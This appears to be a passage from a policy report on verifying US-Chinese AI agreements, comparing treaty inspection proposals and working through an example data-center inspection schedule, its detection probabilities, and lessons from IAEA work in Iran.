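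*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al.) combines six layers of evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. None of the six consists of routine visits, although the cameras and building checks described earlier would require some.

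The three technical layers can probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress, so an agreement that started soon would depend on the other three. If each of those had an independent 50% chance of exposing a prohibited run, together they would have an 88% chance. But they may not be independent, because a small team of loyal engineers could defeat both whistleblower programs and interviews. If those two succeed or fail together, the combined chance falls to 75%.

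Staff remember a run after it has ended, which gives interviews an advantage over a walk through the server hall. The inspectorate can announce an interview in advance without losing the evidence, although the host may use the time to coach its employees. Baker and his co-authors don't say in their summary how often to hold interviews.

### Plan A and the power to stop the chips

Plan A, released in July 2026, recommends a US-Chinese agreement to avoid a race to superintelligence. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a scenario in which the two governments reach a deal in 2029 and developers don't build superintelligence until 2040.

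Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* summarises Plan A's rules on chips. Chip factories, the companies that buy chips and the data centers that house them would all register with the government and accept inspections. A data center would pass only if it was very secure against cyberattacks. If it trained AI models, it would also have to publish basic information such as the size of its training runs, and someone would have to be able to prove that it was running the code it claimed to run. The summary gives no inspection frequency, notice period or quota. It compares the rules to American controls on addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and admit inspectors. The writer isn't neutral, since he discloses in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that he wrote a small part of the plan.

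Plan A's most distinctive feature is software that would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips at any time. Cruder switches would be used until the software is ready. Being able to halt the chips immediately would let inspectors visit less often. In the earlier example of a 29-day run, checks were needed at least every 14 days, partly because governments took ten days to stop a run after inspectors had confirmed it. If governments could stop the run at once, a check every 24 days would be enough.

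The switch wouldn't help as much at Abilene, where a run of 10²⁶ FLOP ends before the five days are up. A government would have to halt the chips on suspicion alone, and an honest host could lose its computing because of a false alarm or an unrelated dispute. Fear of retaliation might restrain both sides. AI Futures Project calls the regime "mutually assured compute destruction". Inspectors would also have the new task of testing that the switches still work.

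### Monitoring continuously and visiting when something looks wrong

About 60 specialists and students spent two days in April 2026 looking for lessons for AI in a database of arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 verification mechanisms from 1959 to 2015. They found that inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Their examples of remote monitoring include the IAEA's cameras and seals and the 337 facilities that monitor for nuclear tests.

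They conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring, using data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services as well as measurements that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit when the data showed an anomaly or a member state asked them to, and would make routine visits to the most important sites. Certain anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government had to make the accusation. Governments have historically avoided requesting these inspections when the suspect has a powerful patron.

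Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the 99 mechanisms come from 33 treaties, while Chennery and colleagues, who used the same database at the same event, say they come from 31 agreements. This difference doesn't affect the percentages, because both teams calculate them from the number of mechanisms.

The small numbers behind the ratio are a bigger problem. Chennery and colleagues' figures imply that institutions ran only 21 of the mechanisms and states ran the other 78. Even if all 21 used remote monitoring, a ratio of eight or more means at most nine of the 78 did. Classifying two or three mechanisms differently would noticeably change the ratio.

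The ratio also isn't evidence that remote monitoring works better. Nuclear inspectors return to the same plants for decades, so permanent cameras are worth installing, whereas the Americans and Soviets often had to count missiles that moved around. The two teams also draw different advice from the same data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international organisation for a treaty with many members, while Chennery and colleagues would start with agreements between two parties, in which governments oversee AI laboratories, and prepare an international inspectorate for later.

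Visiting sites in response to anomalies also requires instruments with few false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues' power meters would trigger about 22 unnecessary visits a year across 60 compliant sites, more than New START's entire annual quota. A host that had learned to fool the instruments would trigger no alarms, so inspectors would still need to make some visits without one.

### The terms side by side

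A dash in the table means that the proposal's summary or main account of inspections doesn't set that term.

| Proposal | How often | Notice | Resident inspectors | Yearly quota | Trigger for an extra visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Periodic or continuous, with no interval | Short for challenge inspections | Possible at some sites | – | Suspected violation |
| Scher and Thiergart | – | – | – | – | – |
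| Belfield | Random audits of chips, with no interval | – | – | – | – |
| Harack and colleagues | – | – | Need for humans left open | – | – |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | – | – | – | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | Continuous | – | Ongoing access, at least at first | – | Search for undeclared chips |
| Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it | – | – | – | – | – |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Continuous monitoring, with routine visits to top sites | – | – | – | Anomaly or a state's request |

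The notice and quota columns have the most blanks. "Short notice" could mean two hours, enough time for a host to remove about 12 racks, or two days, enough to remove nearly 300. Anyone drafting an agreement would have to take notice periods and quotas from arms control or calculate them from the length of a prohibited run.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators may become resident at AI companies before any treaty exists. In the first of his essays called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment.

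These evaluators would have access similar to that of employees, so in some ways they would see more than a rival government's inspectors, who might see only hashes and serial numbers. But the company can withdraw its invitation, whereas a host that expelled treaty inspectors would break an international commitment. The evaluators study how dangerous the company's models are and how well it controls them, while treaty inspectors have to find out whether the host is training a model it hasn't disclosed.

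Another difference is whom they can tell what they learn. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works for the evaluation organisation METR, describes a recent METR study of risks at AI companies. METR sent written questions, company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the material. In METR's first exercise inside a company, one employee worked for three weeks without being able to tell his own manager how it was going.

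Such secrecy may be acceptable for a study whose results can wait, but it would defeat the purpose of a treaty inspection, because a 29-day run would end long before the findings reached anyone who could stop it. According to CNA, the signatories of the White House accord also aim to have independent committees of their boards meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. These reviews give a company's directors a better view of what it is doing, but they give neither the US nor the Chinese government a reason to trust the other country's companies.

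Visiting and resident inspectorates would recruit from the same small pool of people. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers in advanced AI earn $500,000–3 million.

### Why the authors disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the rules the proposals are meant to enforce. Large sites can finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP too quickly for visits to enforce a ban on runs above that size. Baker and his co-authors are concerned with thousands of chips working for several months, which gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies time to notice. The draft treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, which power meters can't detect, so it adds interviews and whistleblowers to the monitoring of chips.

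Daley considers a milder rule, under which the United States and China would declare large runs in advance and let each other monitor them, with no limit on size. The rule is meant to warn each side of what the other is building. Finding an undeclared run late would still be useful, so occasional visits and good records might be enough, though they wouldn't be under a ban meant to prevent an irreversible disaster.

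The proposals also assume different amounts of trust. Belfield would first have governments supervise companies on their own territory, and later have an international agency check the governments. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater is a state with ample money and skill. Plan A aims to make trust unnecessary by making nearly all AI research public, so that foreign scientists would see an experiment as soon as the company's own staff did. Planned Obsolescence welcomes this but notes that it would wipe out some of the world's most valuable trade secrets and much of America's lead over China. The Oxford paper plans for states that insist on keeping their work secret, which is probably the safer assumption about two military rivals.

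Authors who agree on the rule and the level of trust can still disagree about how soon the instruments will be ready. The Oxford team expects useful hardware within a few years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely mainly on remote monitoring from the start, but they warn that AI changes every six to 24 months, so the procedures would need constant revision. *Article VII* would let the inspectorate's technical staff make such revisions.

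The prototypes were still at an early stage in 2026, which favours the more cautious view. But more access can't fully make up for the missing instruments, because resident inspectors can't see what the chips are computing. The draft treaty would keep the chips switched off until the inspectorate is satisfied. This would work with today's technology, but it is the condition that a government with billions of dollars in chips is least likely to accept.

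## Drawing up an inspection schedule: a worked example

The published proposals contain no timetable, but the formulas for the length of a run and the odds of a random visit are enough to draft one. This example uses an invented agreement that bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and requires a 90% chance of detecting one before it ends. The host declares 100 data centers: five with 100,000 H100-class chips each, 20 with 10,000 and 75 with 1,000.

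The example assumes, in the inspectors' favour, that they arrive without notice at any hour and recognise a prohibited run whenever they visit during one. A cheating host uses every chip at a site, running at 40% of peak speed as before. It keeps no useful records, so a visit after the run reveals nothing.

### The first schedule

For a 90% chance of detection, the inspectorate must average 2.3 visits per run. A run at a large site lasts only 2.9 days, so the inspectorate needs about 290 visits a year there.

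| Chips per site | Sites | Length of a run | Visits per site per year | Visits to all such sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 | 2.9 days | 290 | 1,452 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 29 days | 29 | 581 |
| 1,000 | 75 | 289 days | 2.9 | 218 |

The schedule requires about 2,250 visits a year, nearly two-thirds of them to the five large sites. Each large site would get 290 visits a year. If two technicians stay for two days each time, those visits add up to 580 days, so teams would constantly overlap. With a day of travel per visit, each large site would need about eight full-time staff. Staffing a permanent post around the clock takes about five inspectors, or ten if they work in pairs. A permanent post would therefore need roughly as many people as the visits but would leave no gaps, while the visits would still miss one run in ten.

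The large sites therefore need resident inspectors, with instruments that show what the chips are doing. Ansari makes the general point that physical inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. With residents at the five large sites, the other 95 still need about 800 visits a year, which would occupy about 22 travelling inspectors.

The full schedule would be demanding compared with the IAEA's workload. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states in 2025. The invented inspectorate would make three-quarters as many visits to a single host. It would visit each data center an average of 22 times, while the IAEA's work in 2024 covered more than 1,300 sites, with a little over two verifications per site.

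The totals for time on site are closer. IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023, according to an agency statement quoted in Nuclear Engineering International. The 2,250 visits in this example would take 9,000 inspector-days, at four per visit. Nuclear inspectors can visit each site less often partly because uranium and plutonium are still there to measure on the next visit, and partly because the agency has nearly 1,400 cameras recording between visits. Even so, the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a growing workload and strained budgets, and lists wider use of remote data transmission among the agency's priorities.

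### Visits in proportion to chips

In the schedule, a site with ten times as many chips gets ten times as many visits. The same rule works for a site of any size:

visits per year = 2.3 × 365 × chips × FLOP per chip per day / FLOP limit.

With the figures above, this is 2.9 visits a year for every 1,000 chips. Doubling the number of chips halves the length of a run but also doubles the visit rate, so the expected number of visits during the run stays at 2.3. The chance of detection is therefore 90% at sites of every size, and the host gains nothing by choosing a larger or smaller one.

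Dividing the same 2,250 visits equally among the sites would give each one 22 or 23. Inspectors would then have a nearly 100% chance of catching a run at a small site and an 83% chance at a middle one, but only a 16% chance at a large one, where the host would presumably carry it out.

The rule also covers a run that the host splits over several sites. Four middle sites working together finish in 7.2 days. Each gets 29 visits a year, so the four get 116, and the expected number of visits in 7.2 days is again 2.3. An uneven split gives the same result. If a large site does half the work and a middle site does the other half, the expected number of visits is 1.15 at each site while it is busy, or 2.3 in total.

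Using only part of a site doesn't help the host either. A run on a tenth of the chips at a large site lasts 29 days, during which inspectors make about 23 visits. Even if they examined only one randomly chosen hall out of ten on each visit, they would still have a 90% chance of finding the run.

All this assumes that visiting one site is enough to reveal the run. It may not be if the agreement permits smaller runs, because each site's share could look like a permitted run. If inspectors had to see two of the four middle sites before realising that the jobs belong together, the chance of detection would fall from 90% to 59%. Detection would be more likely if a team that found any large job could immediately have the other sites checked for a matching one.

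The rule can't cover undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, and they cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. A host could hide such a cluster in an ordinary data center that gets no visits.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table changes the starting assumptions one at a time. The last column gives the chance of detection if the inspectorate keeps to the original schedule, except in the bottom row, where it can make only 18 visits.

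| Changed assumption | Visits needed per large, middle and small site | Total needed | Detection without extra visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290 / 29 / 3 | 2,250 | 90% |
| A visit recognises a run half the time | 581 / 58 / 6 | 4,500 | 68% |
| The host can pause before inspectors arrive | No number is enough | – | 0% |
| Records last three months | 9 / 7 / 2 | 350 | At least 95%, often after the run |
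| A third of the FLOP is enough | 871 / 87 / 9 | 6,750 | 54% |
| A yearly cap of 18 visits | 290 / 29 / 3 | 2,250 | 1.8% |

If inspectors recognise a run only half the time, they have to visit twice as often, and even that won't work if the same disguise fools every team.

Pausing training for inspections weakens the schedule most, because extra visits then only slow the run down. If the host gets 24 hours' notice and inspectors stay for two days, it can train only when no notice has arrived in the past three days. At a large site with 290 visits a year, the host can train 9% of the time, so a 2.9-day run takes about a month. At a middle site, a 29-day run takes 37 days.

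Lasting records cut the requirement from 2,250 visits to about 350. They also nearly remove the difference between large and middle sites, because the three months in which a visit can find the records matter more than whether the run took three days or 29. But this schedule no longer meets the agreement's goal, because nine visits a year to a large site give only a 7% chance of discovering a run before it ends. The schedule suits an agreement whose goal allows discovery after a run ends.

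If better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with a third of the FLOP, the parties have to lower the limit to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to keep that model out of reach, and every site then needs three times as many visits. The inspectorate would also have to add smaller sites to its list, because about 350 H100-class chips can reach the new limit in nine months, compared with about 1,100 for the original limit.

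Progress averages roughly a factor of three a year, but it can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. After an improvement of that size, the inspectorate would need to make about 16,000 visits a year. If it kept making 2,250, its chance of detection would fall to 27%.

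A cap of 18 visits a year, the total under New START, would make random visits almost useless against runs that leave no trace. Using all 18 at the large sites would raise the chance of catching such a run there to 2.8%, but leave the other 95 sites unwatched. If records last three months, 18 visits give an 11% chance of detection. Under such a cap, the parties would need resident inspectors or instruments whose work doesn't count towards the quota.

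These changes can combine. If inspectors recognise half the runs and developers need a third of the FLOP, the inspectorate needs six times as many visits as in the original case, or 13,500. The first schedule would then have a 32% chance of detection. An inspectorate that planned for 90% under favourable assumptions would probably achieve much less.

### When to change a site's visit rate

Negotiators could write the formula into the agreement instead of a fixed number of visits. The number of visits to a site would then change whenever its chips or the FLOP limit changed, without a new negotiation. To compare different chips, inspectors would convert them to H100-equivalents. At the 16-bit speeds used earlier, 10,000 Rubin chips count as 40,000 H100s, so a site with that many would need 116 visits a year.

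The inspection rate has to rise on the day new chips come into use. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, states update their chip registers at least every 90 days. If a middle site grew to 50,000 chips just after an update and inspectors kept to the old rate, they would have only a 37% chance of catching a run there until the next update. The draft also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, which would give the inspectorate time to adjust.

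Inspectors should visit more often for a limited time after finding evidence of a problem. After a broken seal at a middle site, for example, they could double their visits for three months. This adds about seven visits and raises the chance of catching a run in that period from 90% to 99%. The increase should end on a fixed date unless inspectors find something else. Otherwise, an honest host could face extra visits indefinitely because a technician broke a seal by accident.

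The inspectorate also has to measure how often its teams recognise a run. It could arrange with the host to start a permitted training job at some sites, without telling the visiting teams which ones. If the teams identified 80% of these jobs, the inspectorate would divide the visit rate by 0.8 and visit a middle site 36 times a year instead of 29.

A site needs fewer visits if its chips run more slowly. The draft treaty would let the inspectorate's technical staff limit how many operations per second chips perform. If a large site could run at only a tenth of its normal speed, a prohibited run would take 29 days and the site would need 29 visits a year. Inspectors would have to be sure that the host couldn't remove the restriction between visits. Visits could also become less frequent after inspectors had confirmed that chips were destroyed, or after instruments had proved reliable enough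 to replace some visits.

The draft suggests that more sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. That is a reasonable trade if the monitoring works. If it doesn't, the host has a strong reason to call its largest data centers sensitive.

A clean record alone is a poor reason to reduce visits, because inspectors would also find nothing if the host were waiting for fewer visits before starting a run. If inspectors halved visits to a middle site after three clean years, the host could then start a run with a 32% chance of escaping detection.

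To respond to sudden technical progress, the draft lets the head of the technical staff lower a FLOP limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, approves it. An inspectorate that tied its number of visits to the limit would need enough spare staff to triple that number at once, perhaps for only a month.

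### What to presume when inspectors lose access

When inspectors can't enter a site, it is safest to presume that its chips have been working on a prohibited run since the last reliable check. The inspectorate can then calculate the most that the host could have computed. A middle site closed for ten days could have performed 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the limit. The inspectorate can no longer rule out a complete run after 29 days at a middle site, or after 2.9 days at a large one.

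If the host closed all 100 sites at once and could connect their chips, the chips could together reach the limit in about nine hours. The inspectorate should therefore add up the possible FLOP across all closed sites instead of judging each site separately.

The presumption describes what inspectors know and does not imply that the host is guilty. The IAEA has had to make this distinction in Iran. It inspected sites there almost daily before the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iran then suspended cooperation. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but not to the bombed ones that had held much of the uranium.

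The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, or about ten significant quantities. A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that the agency could not give the size or location of Iran's enriched uranium stock. By November 2026 the agency had gone 17 months without verifying this material, for which its timeliness goal is one month. It said it could not conclude that no uranium had been diverted, though it did not accuse Iran of diverting any.

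Access to one site doesn't make up for losing access to another. Inspectors made their regular quarterly visit to the Bushehr power plant in early June 2026 but learned nothing there about the missing uranium. Satellite images helped only a little, showing vehicles moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles carried. Infrared images of a data center might similarly show that it was running but not what it was computing.

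A host may also have a serious reason to keep inspectors out. Iran told the agency that normal inspections were impossible while it faced military threats, and The Business Times reports that Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks. A government might have the same fear about inspections of its largest data centers. The inspectorate can accept that the danger is real and still say that it doesn't know what happened while its inspectors were away.

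The response would have to be much faster than in Iran's case. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, about 15 months after the first attacks. A large data center could complete more than 150 runs of 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. Under New START, inspections stopped when the pandemic began and did not resume before the treaty expired.

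One remedy is to let data centers operate only while inspectors have access. Scher and colleagues note that American slaughterhouses can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. Similarly, a large data center could be required to switch off its AI chips when resident inspectors had to leave. Inspectors could confirm the shutdown by remotely reading an electricity meter outside the site. Middle sites could have a grace period of a few days, because the host would need longer to finish a run there.

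When access resumes, the host should account for the gap. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* explains that Iran has to send the IAEA a special report on the location and condition of its nuclear material after events such as attacks or earthquakes. A data center's report would list its chips and include the job logs and saved models from the gap. If the records are missing or can't be trusted, the inspectorate should keep reporting that it can't rule out a run during the gap, even after normal visits resume.

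### Signs that a schedule is failing

Random dates produce some clusters, so weekday patterns are a better sign of a problem. At a middle site with 29 random visits a year, about eight should begin on a weekend, and the chance that none do is roughly one in 17,000. If none did, staff were probably ignoring the draw or the host was refusing to open on those days.

Visits can also cluster across the whole program. The 20 middle sites should receive about 145 visits each quarter, and chance alone will rarely move this by more than 25. If inspectors made 95 visits in the summer and 195 in the autumn, they probably missed visits in the summer and made them up in the autumn. The yearly total would look correct, but the host could have cheated in the summer with much less risk of being caught.

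Inspectors can expect only two or three visits during a run, so a host that could repeatedly postpone those visits until the run was over would escape detection, even if it accepted the other 26 visits that year. The completion rate would still be about 90%, so an inspectorate that reported only that rate would miss the problem.

A postponed visit may also never happen. The IAEA had planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. According to The Times of Israel, 17 months later the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. The agreement could allow delays only for listed emergencies, to prevent data center hosts from choosing the dates of inspections.

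Short gaps in an instrument's record can add up to enough time for a complete run. An instrument that works 99% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year, and a large site needs only 69 hours to reach the limit. A host that could cause the faults, or knew when they would happen, could train during the gaps and pause in between. The instruments at a large site would have to work more than 99.9% of the time to keep total downtime each year below a tenth of the time a run takes. At a middle site, they could be down for ten times as long.

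Inspectors should also check when the gaps occur. Random faults should be as common when a site is quiet as when its chips are busy, and no more common just after inspectors leave. If sensors repeatedly fail when power use is high, inspectors should treat each failure as a loss of access and count the missing hours towards a possible run. They should also install a second sensor with its own power supply, so that one fault can't disable both sensors.
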